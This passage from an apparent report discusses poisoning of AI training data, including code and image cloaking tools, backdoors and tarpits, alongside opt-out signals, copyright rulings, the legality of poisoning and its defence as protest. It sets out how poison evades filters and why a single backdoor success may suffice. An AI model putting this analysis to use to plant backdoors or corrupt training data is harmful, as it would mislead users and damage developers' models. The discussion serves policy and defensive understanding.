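The two best existing filters caught 41% and 54% of the poison, but the poisoned share of the data fell only from 10% to 7.9% and 8.2%. This implies that they also discarded about 24% and 43% of the clean code. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite poisoned code, its accuracy was only 6%.

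The last-mover argument applies to these results too. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a builder who has kept the code can try again with a much stronger model. The builder could also run FunPoison on clean programs and train a remover on the results, as LightShed did with pictures. Xiao and colleagues did train one detector this way, and it wrongly flagged all the clean code, but one failure is weak evidence that a better detector is impossible.

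FunPoison is also untested in pretraining from scratch and in languages other than Java. One owner can easily poison 10% of their own dataset, which may deter someone from fine-tuning on it. But that code would be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus, where general damage depends on the poisoned share. Poisoning 10% of the corpus would take a huge number of owners, and Xiao and colleagues advise against using the tool by default in collaborative open-source projects.

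Ordinary prose is harder to change without anyone noticing. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) altered text datasets by inserting rare words associated with particular answers. After fine-tuning on the altered data, models including GPT-4o did worse on clean test questions than they had before. The method works for datasets with fixed labels, such as positive and negative reviews, but novelists and newspapers seem unlikely to publish sentences with stray words in them.

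### Fresh poison, frozen models and short-lived work

The last-mover argument is strongest when a poisoner wants to protect one particular work for a long time. Tarpits and Poison Fountain aren't meant to protect a particular work. If builders learn to filter today's generated pages, the operators can change tomorrow's. Builders can still apply a new filter to pages they saved earlier, but discarding junk doesn't give them anything the operators wanted to withhold. An arms race here can therefore last as long as builders need new pages.

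Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a facial recognition company could avoid cloaks by using only photographs from before the first cloaking tools existed. A language model developer could similarly train only on old crawls, but the model would then lack information about recent events.

Constant variation could help artists too. If every user's cloak depended on a secret random number, a remover trained on one person's pictures might not work on another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described this as an open problem in 2021 and noted that such cloaks could still fail against later models. The Glaze Project says its changes differ from one artwork to the next, but LightShed still learned to remove them.

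The advantage reverses once training ends. The builder can't change a finished model without training it again, while everyone else can keep looking for its weaknesses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues similarly argue that people who alter their appearance to fool a facial recognition system already in use have the advantage, because they can adapt to the system.

A builder that can't afford to retrain may have to keep using a poisoned model. It may also pass the poison on, because companies often train new versions from old ones, as Stability AI did with several versions of Stable Diffusion. If the builder has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them, just as an artist can't recall a published picture.

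Protecting a work is also harder than sabotaging a model because protection has to succeed every time. Suppose that each new model has a probability p of defeating a cloak, independently of the others. The chance that the cloak survives n models is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that any one model defeats the cloak, is 10%, the cloak has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 models. A poisoner planting a backdoor may be satisfied with a single success. With a 10% chance in each model, the probability of at least one success in 20 models is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, because builders copy one another's methods, but the cloak would still have to survive every model while the poisoner may need only one success.

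The argument is also weaker for works that soon lose their value. A face or an artist's style may stay useful to a builder for a decade, but interest in an illustration for this month's news can fade within weeks. If a work loses half its value in every period of length h, and a builder needs a time D to defeat its cloak, the share of the value that has gone by then is

1 − 2^(−D/h).

Glaze came out in March 2023, and Hönig and colleagues published noisy upscaling in June 2024, 15 months later. A work made when Glaze came out would have lost the following share of its value by then:

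| Time to lose half its value | Share lost in 15 months |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% |
| 1 year | 58% |
| 10 years | 8% |

These figures overstate the protection Glaze offered. Noisy upscaling used tools that already existed when Glaze came out, so a forger could have discovered the method on the first day.

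## Opt-out signals and crawler blocking

An artist who cloaks a picture expects companies to copy it anyway. Most people who object to AI training can first try refusing permission, which takes less effort than cloaking and leaves their work unchanged. A site owner can publish a machine-readable request, forbid training in the site's terms, label individual works, block crawlers or ask their operators to pay. Each method fails in some cases. In October 2026 four large AI companies backed a new shared signal, but it fixes only some of these failures.

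### How robots.txt works

Robots.txt is a text file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that each crawler may visit. It dates from the mid-1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted it formally in 2022. Suppose the author of the bicycle guide wants to keep out GPTBot and ClaudeBot, the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic. The file would contain these lines:

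```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

Nothing forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues note in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that all the major search engines do so anyway, partly out of self-interest. The file steers them away from useless pages, such as endless calendars, and obeying it gives site owners less reason to use hostile tactics, such as tarpits, against crawlers.

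Robots.txt is an awkward way to refuse AI training. A site's owner has to name each crawler, and new ones keep appearing. A wildcard rule covers every crawler the file doesn't name, including those of search engines. A rule can apply to a single page or folder, but only the site's owner can add one, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's website can't use robots.txt to opt them out. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt outs* argues that few rights holders know about robots.txt, and that some who do will keep putting off using it.

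The file also governs only crawlers' visits to a page, not what happens to the page afterwards. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* on October 22 that Google's Gary Illyes had made this point in a video. Eight days later, Google agreed to read a training preference from the same file.

### How much of the web has refused

Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets built from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each dataset, about 3,950 after overlaps, and a random sample of 10,000 sites that appear in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to get monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as fully restricted if it shut out the crawlers of at least one of seven organisations: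 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

By April 2024, more than 28% of the text from C4's largest sites was fully restricted, along with about 5% of C4 as a whole. A year earlier, the figure for the largest sites in all three datasets had been under 3%. News sites changed most, with the restricted share of their text rising from 3% to nearly 45%. The sharp rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended in 2023, which gave site owners names to list in robots.txt.

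The 28% figure doesn't mean that any one company lost 28% of the text, because a site that barred only OpenAI counted in full. The rates for individual crawlers were lower:

| Crawler | Share of text from C4's largest sites that was closed to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
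| Google Search | 1.0% |

Some of these differences probably reflect how well known each company was. A site owner who objected to all AI training but had heard only of ChatGPT might have blocked GPTBot and no other crawler.

The table also shows that at least 12.6% of the text (25.9% minus 13.3%) came from sites that barred OpenAI's crawler but let Common Crawl copy their pages into an archive that anyone, including OpenAI, can download. That is almost half of the text that owners had tried to keep from OpenAI.

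Later figures count different things. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 17% of the websites that use Cloudflare blocked AI training and under 1% blocked search. The 17% figure isn't evidence that refusals have fallen since 2024, because it counts a small blog as much as a newspaper and is affected by Cloudflare's default settings. The search figure does agree with the earlier audit, since very few owners in either count were willing to give up search traffic.

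### Whether crawlers obey

Good measurements of compliance are scarce. According to an article that Rijo links to, TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access, found in 2026 that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that site owners had disallowed. Page fetchers retrieve a page when a chatbot needs it for a user's request, so this figure doesn't measure how training crawlers behave. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, reports that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers but that most user-triggered fetchers ignore it.

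Site owners can count only the crawlers they recognise. A crawler that poses as an ordinary browser won't appear in the statistics, which may therefore understate how common evasion is.

### Terms, labels and registries

Terms of service can express more than robots.txt, such as allowing search and academic research but forbidding commercial AI training. By April 2024, terms that restricted crawling covered 45% of the text in C4. But Longpre and colleagues report that most crawlers ignore them, and that a site's terms often contradict its robots.txt. The terms may still matter in court, which the next section covers.

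Labels inside an image file can stay with the image when someone copies it to another website. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, lists several, including a standard data-mining field and a statement attached to the image's record of origin. Web pages can also carry an informal "noai" tag, which came from a policy the art site DeviantArt adopted in 2022. IPTC found that sites rarely use these methods consistently. Text extraction also removes the code that contains the "noai" tag, so a corpus builder will miss the tag unless they look for it first.

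A registry is a central list of works whose owners have refused to allow AI training, which builders can check before they train a model. Spawning, the company that tested Glaze, runs one. Listed works can be hard to recognise. A list of web addresses misses copies posted elsewhere, and a list of file hashes, like the hash checks on image datasets, misses any picture that a website has resized or re-saved. A registry also works only if builders choose to check it.

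### Blocking crawlers and charging them

A server can refuse to send a page. The simplest method is to return an error to any crawler that gives a particular name, but this doesn't stop a crawler that gives a false one. Cloudflare also identifies crawlers by their behaviour, so it can block some that give false names.

For sites that depend on search, the main difficulty has been that Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from September 15 it would apply customers' training blocks to these mixed-use crawlers too, which would have cut the sites off from Google Search. It then changed the plan. On September 15 it introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training and turned existing training blocks into a robots.txt rule. Customers now have four choices:

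| Setting | Training-only crawlers | Mixed-use crawlers from Google, Apple and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Let in | Let in |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Let in, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, including for search |

Disallow AI Training blocks the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon use only for training. Google still gets the pages, and the site owner has to trust it not to train on them. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls the three mixed-use crawlers "accountable" and presents the arrangement as a model shared with their operators. The arrangement may also give those operators an advantage, because a company that runs a popular search engine receives text that its rivals can't collect.

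Cloudflare has also tried charging AI companies. It first offered a way to charge crawlers for each visit, then in July 2026 moved to paying publishers when their content shapes an AI answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). Payment per answer suits live search, where a chatbot's operator knows which pages it looked up, but works poorly for training because nobody can reliably trace an answer to the pages the model learned from. Charging for visits avoids that problem, but a company has little reason to pay for a page it can get free from Common Crawl.

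### The shared training opt-out

On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a proposal for a robots.txt rule that names a use of the content instead of a crawler. The author of the bicycle guide could write:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /free-guides/
```

The more specific path takes priority, so this disallows training on everything except the free guides. One rule replaces a long list of crawlers and also applies to any company that joins later.

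Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day, but the four companies have made different commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, compares the dates:

| Company | Commitment | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Follow the signal for training, with a separate preference for AI answers | February 1, 2027 |
| Google | Treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended | Aims for early 2027 |
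| OpenAI | Follow the signal and keep its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Has started building support | No date |

Anthropic's commitment is the least formal. Sasson's *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026) says that Anthropic had announced nothing by October 30, but Rijo cites a message that Kelley sent to an IETF mailing list that afternoon. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes its support as voluntary.

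Meta, Amazon and Alibaba, which runs the Qwen crawler, are not among the four.

Old robots.txt rules don't carry over to this system. Sasson points out that a wildcard rule never matches the new name, so a site that has barred every crawler still hasn't expressed a preference about training. Having no rule doesn't count as permission either.

The new rule covers only what a company does with a page after visiting it, so it doesn't stop crawlers from visiting or help an owner whose server is struggling under the load. It also makes violations harder to detect. If GPTBot visits a site that has barred it, the server's log records the visit. Under the shared signal, a company that respects the owner's wishes may make exactly the same visits as one that ignores them.

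Refusing training at Google also removes a site from Gemini's answers, because Google-Extended covers both training Gemini and looking up pages for its answers, which Google calls grounding. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a Google post explaining that a site can override the shared signal by specifically allowing Google-Extended. That restores the site to Gemini's answers but also permits training. Sasson found no way to allow one without the other.

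Microsoft separates the two, but its changeover could leave some owners' pages unprotected. Many sites now use the NoArchive and NoCache tags to limit how Microsoft uses their pages for AI. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags across the whole site. An owner who converts a few pages first could therefore remove the protection from all the others.

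### The dispute at the IETF

Kelley's proposal isn't an IETF standard. Anyone can submit a document of this kind, and people submit more than 1,000 a year (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The IETF's AI Preferences working group, which began nearly two years earlier, has two drafts that are further along. One defines categories of use, and the other adds a new kind of line to robots.txt for stating preferences about those categories. Kelley borrowed the group's definition of training but kept to the existing robots.txt format, which many crawlers can already read. Cooper thinks that support from four such large companies could make Kelley's proposal the standard in practice, whatever the working group decides.

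The group's hardest argument is over what else an owner should be able to refuse. In September 2026, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, proposed three categories:

- AI training means using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- AI use means giving a work to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly.
- Search means selecting works and sending people to them, with links and short excerpts but no generated summaries.

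Cooper reports that the group has made progress on training and has mostly agreed on search, at least provisionally. Members still disagree about AI use, which matters a great deal to publishers because it covers chatbot answers that may replace visits to their sites. Cooper also finds it notable that the October proposal has no search preference, although Google and Microsoft together have almost the whole search market. By including one, the two companies could have made it easy for a site to accept search and refuse training in the same place.

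Even the training category excludes models that only classify, rank or score, so a corpus builder could respect an owner's refusal and still train a quality filter on the page. Keller and Thomson also state that their vocabulary does not ensure that anyone follows a preference.

European regulation has added to the disagreement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the IETF's work on signals rest on different assumptions about scope and legal basis, according to Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026). Many people had expected the code to refer to the IETF's signals.

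### Which failures the new signal repairs

| Failure | Does the shared opt-out repair it? |
|---|---|
| Companies ignore the signal | Only for companies that take part and keep their word |
| The signal can't express what the owner wants | Mostly for training, but not for AI answers |
| Someone else holds a copy | Not clearly |
| A company already has the data | No |
| Refusal costs search traffic | Partly |

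Site owners who want to refuse only AI training benefit most, because they no longer need to keep track of the participating companies' crawler names. An artist whose work appears on someone else's website still has to persuade that site's owner to add the rule.

Copies remain a problem because the opt-out signal is set on the website and isn't copied with the text. An AI developer who takes a page from Common Crawl would have to check the original site's robots.txt file. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention copies from other sources or pages the company collected before their owners opted out.

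Old data may be the harder problem. The crawl behind C4 dates from April 2019, more than four years before the 2023 surge in refusals, and people can still download the dataset. Neither refusals nor poisoning can change those old copies. Fox adds that refusing now affects only future training and can't remove what a model has already learned.

Refusing training through the new signal won't remove a site from ordinary Google or Bing results, but it can reduce the site's visibility, since Google will also leave it out of Gemini's web-based answers. The AI summaries in Google Search have a separate control. Search Engine Journal reports that before 2026, sites couldn't keep a page out of those summaries without also keeping it out of Search. The UK's competition regulator then required Google to offer a choice, but Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely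 use* describes publishers as unsure how much protection it gives them. Fox recommends that most sites allow both search and training, because being absent from AI products also has disadvantages.

The shared signal may soon be an easy alternative to poisoning for owners who mainly want to keep their work out of future models from these four companies. It offers much less to owners whose work is already in the datasets, or who don't believe the companies will keep their promises.

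### The open-web objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes much of this effort. Writing for the EFF, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* that automated access has many uses besides AI. Journalists use it to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old pages, and shoppers rely on it to compare prices. Tools for turning crawlers away give site owners a veto over all these uses.

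Noble is most worried about a separate IETF project called Web Bot Auth, which would let websites verify a crawler's identity cryptographically. This would solve the problem of false names, but a site could then admit only crawlers on an approved list and charge for a place on it, which would shut out researchers, archivists and small companies that can't pay. The EFF also objects to preference signals, which could become legally binding in some countries.

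Some evidence supports this concern. In the 2024 audit, some of the largest sites had barred Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, whose collections researchers use for many purposes unrelated to AI training.

Publishers reply that the open web depended on a bargain that AI companies have broken. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026), most sites let search engines crawl them for free for 30 years and received links in return. AI companies now use the same pages to train models and answer questions, so fewer readers visit the source. If publishing no longer pays, the open web will have less good material for anyone to crawl. Noble accepts that many of these economic worries are understandable, and that AI crawlers can slow a site or take it offline.

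Readers and small developers have interests here too. In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, digitalmedusa complains that UK and EU consultations have concentrated on copyright owners and neglected how everyone else wants to use the internet and AI.

The EFF's argument is stronger against blocking than against a preference that covers only training. Under the October signal, archivists and journalists can still collect pages, and websites don't have to decide who may visit. But publishers who don't trust a promise they can't check will probably keep blocking. Because AI companies can download Common Crawl's archive, some publishers will block its crawler too, and researchers will lose access to the same pages.

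## What the law gives data owners, and how it treats poisoning

In the European Union, a properly expressed opt-out from AI training has legal force against companies. In the United States it has very little force, because a company whose training counts as fair use doesn't need permission. Owners who win in court usually receive money years later, and the model keeps what it learned from their data. Some poisoners see these failures as a reason to act for themselves, though no court seems to have decided whether poisoning is legal.

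### The European opt-out

Text and data mining is the EU's legal term for using software to analyse large amounts of digital material. The 2019 Copyright Directive has two exceptions that let people copy works for this purpose without permission. Article 3 covers research organisations, and owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works on the open web, the owner should do this by "machine-readable" means.

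Courts have disagreed about what that requires. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) compares three rulings. An Amsterdam court held in late 2024 that software must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. A Danish court held in October 2025 that a ban on scraping on an ordinary policy page was enough. Neither case concerned AI training.

The third case came closer. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the nonprofit behind the image datasets described earlier, for downloading photographs from a website to check whether their captions matched. The website's terms reserved the owners' rights in ordinary prose. The first court thought this was probably machine-readable, since language models can interpret prose. A Hamburg appeal court disagreed in December 2025. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v.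 LAION)*, it held that a reservation in natural language did not meet the standard in 2021, when LAION copied the photographs. Software had to be able to act on the reservation automatically as well as read it.

Because this test depends on the technology of the time, Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying done in 2025. An opt-out written as a plain sentence may therefore be valid now, although it wasn't five years ago. The ruling isn't final, as a case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, lists an appeal as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

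LAION also won because the court accepted it as a research organisation under Article 3, and owners cannot opt out of that exception. A company that uses LAION's list has to download the pictures again, and it needs its own exception for those copies. Owners can therefore still refuse at that stage, provided the company checks for opt-outs.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. An accompanying code of practice commits signatories to follow robots.txt and other machine-readable protocols, according to *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. In late 2025 the European Commission consulted on a list of further protocols that developers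 would have to recognise.

The Commission can fine a company that neglects these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to the data owner, who would still have to sue under copyright law. The EU also intends the copyright duty to cover models that companies train elsewhere and then sell in Europe, but Cooper and colleagues call this legally doubtful.

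An owner may have a stronger case when a model has memorised their work. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models could reproduce song lyrics, and decided that the text and data mining exception didn't cover this. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* notes that critics accused the court of taking a short cut. The ruling does little for owners whose pages no model can reproduce.

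### Fair use in the United States

American law has no opt-out of this kind. Copying is lawful if it is fair use. Courts decide this by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair use and artificial intelligence 2026 update* (2026) finds that purpose and market effect played a large role in the two main rulings on chatbots. Two judges of the same California court issued the rulings two days apart in June 2025, in cases that authors brought against Anthropic and Meta.

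The Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, treats three uses of books separately. Training Claude on them was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". Buying printed books, scanning them and throwing away the paper was also fair use. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, planning to keep them permanently as a general library, and the judge held that this was not fair use.

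In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the second judge also ruled for the company, but thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful. Cooper and colleagues quote the judge as saying that Meta won because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, also attributes the result to poor lawyering. Meta's books had also come from pirate sites, but this judge considered the downloading together with the training it was for, whereas the first judge had treated it as a separate wrong.

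The first ruling by a US appeals court came on September 29, 2026, and went against Ross Intelligence, which had built and trained a search engine for court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions with graded answers, drawing on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that editors at the legal database Westlaw write. The lower court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The use was not fair because Ross hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for much the same purpose.

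Ross's product only returned passages from existing opinions, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the chatbot cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Williams (2026) wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the question was still unsettled on November 5.

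These rulings offer little to people who publish on the open web. The bicycle guide's author can't easily accuse a company of piracy for copying a page that the author's own site sends to any visitor. The better argument is that people who get repair advice from a chatbot no longer visit the site. The judge in *Kadrey* might accept that argument if given good evidence, but the judge in *Bartz* rejected a similar one about competing books.

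Refusing scraping in advance doesn't help data owners much either. In late 2025 a New York judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a protection measure by ignoring robots.txt, because the file doesn't control access to a site. Terms of service have also proved weak. In 2024 a California judge held that Meta's terms didn't stop the company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out.

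Congress could change this, and a bipartisan Senate bill would make companies liable unless they get explicit consent. However, the White House's March 2026 recommendations described training on copyrighted material as fair use and left the matter to the courts, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026).

### What the settlements paid for

The piracy finding led to the largest known copyright recovery. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the owners of some 482,000 books, as Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reported. Owners filed claims for about 91% of the titles. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at roughly $3,127 per book after fees, which authors usually split equally with their publishers. In August, two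 groups of lawyers appealed over fees, and a claimant whose objections the judge had rejected appealed against the settlement itself. The payment date was still unknown after these appeals.

The settlement compensates owners for the pirated downloads but doesn't give them a right to refuse training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep the books it had bought and scanned, according to *Judge endorses Anthropic's $1.5 bn copyright settlement*. Under the reasoning in *Bartz*, a company can avoid a $3,000 claim by buying a second-hand copy for a few dollars, and the author has no say in either case.

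Other owners have negotiated licences. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, including a News Corp agreement with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million. Warner Music settled its disputes with the music generators Suno and Udio in late 2025 and signed licences with both. These deals give large publishers a real choice, but a company has little reason to negotiate with the owner of one small website, because drawing up the contract would cost more than the pages are worth to it.

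### Britain and the disclosure laws

British owners have stronger rights on paper. The UK's mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, but it retreated in March 2026 after an outcry from artists.

Those rights apply only to copying in the UK. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy, because its weights don't store the pictures. A week later, the Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's models.

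Disclosure laws should make it easier to find out which developers used which data. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary must name the datasets' sources or owners and state whether the datasets include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The EU's template goes further by asking large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

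Neither law requires a list of individual works. The bicycle guide's author might learn that a company used Common Crawl, but not whether the guide remained after filtering. A site with a few dozen pages is also unlikely to appear among the top domains. The summaries are more useful to a newspaper or a regulator.

### Why a legal right may not help

Evidence can be hard to get even in a lawsuit. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing over it when the judge ruled. Cooper and colleagues argue that this kind of secrecy makes copyright hard to enforce. The settlement was possible partly because the largest pirate collections came with catalogues of titles, which lawyers could use to start a list of books, but a web crawl has no catalogue of authors.

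Lawsuits are also slow. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued Ross in 2020, and the 2026 appeal still didn't end the case. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross shut its product in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. An individual artist might run out of money that soon too, though a large AI company would not. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that litigation is too expensive, complex and unpredictable for most individual artists. Class actions spread the cost but give each member little control.

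Small owners in the United States face a further obstacle, because they generally have to register a copyright before suing and can claim the fixed statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work only if they registered early enough. Few bloggers register each post. Without early registration, the bicycle guide's author would have to prove an actual loss, which for one page may be a few cents. The Anthropic settlement also left out books without a timely registration.

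The threat of paying damages might still deter a company. Its average cost for ignoring a refusal is

chance of having to pay × amount paid.

If one owner in a thousand discovers the copying, sues and wins $3,000, the average recovery is $3 per work before legal fees. A class action can greatly raise an owner's chance of recovering money, as it did for the pirated books. The chance is probably still small for ordinary web pages, because many of their owners have neither registrations nor proof.

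Even owners who win or settle a lawsuit rarely get their work removed from the model, because retraining would usually cost far more than paying damages. The Anthropic settlement, for example, didn't require any retraining. Payment may satisfy owners who wanted money, but not those who wanted to keep their work out of training.

### Poison on one's own website

No court appears to have ruled on whether poisoning AI training data is unlawful. Older computer-crime cases suggest what a prosecutor or an AI company would have to prove.

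The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage another person's computer without authorisation. It defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system, so a backdoor in a model might qualify. It is less clear that a poisoner has transmitted anything without authorisation, because the website's owner put the page on their own server, the company's crawler requested it, and the corpus builder chose to train on it.

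Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a program or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary email, but not to messages meant to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a company crawling the web similarly accepts ordinary pages, including bad ones, but not pages written to corrupt its model. The defence could reply that Lennon sent the emails, whereas the company fetched the page itself, perhaps after the owner had told it not to.

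Purpose would matter under both statutes. Cloudflare's accurate decoy pages would be easy to defend, but Iocaine would be harder to defend because it is advertised as deadly poison. An artist who cloaks a painting is probably safer than someone who plants a backdoor, because the artist alters their own work to protect it and most of the effect falls on people who copy it.

A company would also have to show that particular pages caused the damage. That might be possible for a backdoor with a distinctive trigger, but one protester's buggy code has no measurable effect on a large model's general quality. Suing would be risky for the company, because it would have to admit copying the pages and might have to disclose much more about its training data. If the pages had carried an opt-out, the website's owner could sue in return. These difficulties may be one reason no case has reached judgment.

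Other duties could apply even where computer-crime law doesn't. A hosting company's terms may forbid harmful content. A publisher that sold its archive to an AI company and secretly added poisoned data to it would almost certainly breach its contract. False claims about a rival's cars could break advertising law or amount to defamation, whether or not a model ever learned them. Someone who published dangerous medical advice to mislead crawlers might also be liable to a reader who was harmed by it.

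### Poison on other people's websites

Planting poison on someone else's site usually carries more legal risk than putting it on your own. Breaking into a server to change its pages is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. The site's owner is then a victim too, and doesn't have to prove that the poison affected any model.

Most of the poisoning routes researchers have studied don't involve a break-in. Comment sections are open to strangers, but posting through thousands of automated accounts will normally break the site's rules, and computer-crime law could apply if the poster evades a ban. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a false edit timed to enter a snapshot breaks its rules. A person who buys an expired domain owns it and may publish different pictures there. Serving a false image to people who expect the original looks more like deception, although the buyer never promised them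 anything.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. It names data poisoning but doesn't make it an offence. A developer that trained such a system on unchecked web pages might be in breach even if the poisoner had broken no law. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so this duty doesn't cover most of the models that learn from the open web.

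### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Some people defend poisoning as a form of protest. They argue that companies took people's work without asking, ignored many of those who refused, and kept the copies they already had. Courts, they say, take years and can't remove the work from a finished model. In their view, poisoning is one of the few remedies open to people without money or lawyers, and it makes it more expensive for companies to take work without consent. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum made a similar case in *Obfuscation* (2015) for feeding misleading data to surveillance systems when people can neither refuse collection nor see how others use their data.

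The comparison with civil disobedience is imperfect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change a law or policy, by people who accept the legal consequences. Poisoning one's own pages may not break any law, in which case it is closer to self-help. It is also hard to do in public. Poison Fountain can announce its campaign, but a protester who published a list of poisoned pages would help corpus builders filter them out. Many of the people involved also use pseudonyms, so they aren't offering to face the consequences.

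The most serious objection to poisoning is the harm to users who didn't take anyone's work, such as a programmer whose AI assistant suggests faulty code or a patient who gets wrong advice. Protesters can reply that their doses are too small for any user to notice, but poison that weak puts pressure on the company only if it spends money removing it. Raising a company's filtering costs is therefore easier to justify than corrupting its model. For the same reason, nonsense that a filter can catch is easier to defend than a hidden backdoor or a plausible falsehood about medicine.

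Poison can also hurt developers who respect opt-outs. Poison in a public code repository or in someone else's comments reaches developers whether or not they respect opt-outs. Open projects may suffer most, since they usually have less money for filtering than the companies that angered the protesters. A tarpit that robots.txt places off limits is the fairest form of protest, because it traps only the crawlers that ignore robots.txt.

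Rawls also thought that people should normally try legal means first. Until 2026, owners could fairly say that refusing had failed. If the shared opt-out works as its four backers have promised, that argument will be weaker for new pages on sites those companies crawl. It will remain strong for work that companies copied years ago, but poisoning new pages can't undo that copying.

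## Who poisons, why, and what a coordinated group can achieve

Some content owners might stop poisoning their data if companies reliably respected their refusals or paid them. But propagandists want their material in as many training sets as possible, so a better opt-out wouldn't stop them. How much consent could reduce poisoning therefore depends on who the poisoners are and what they want.

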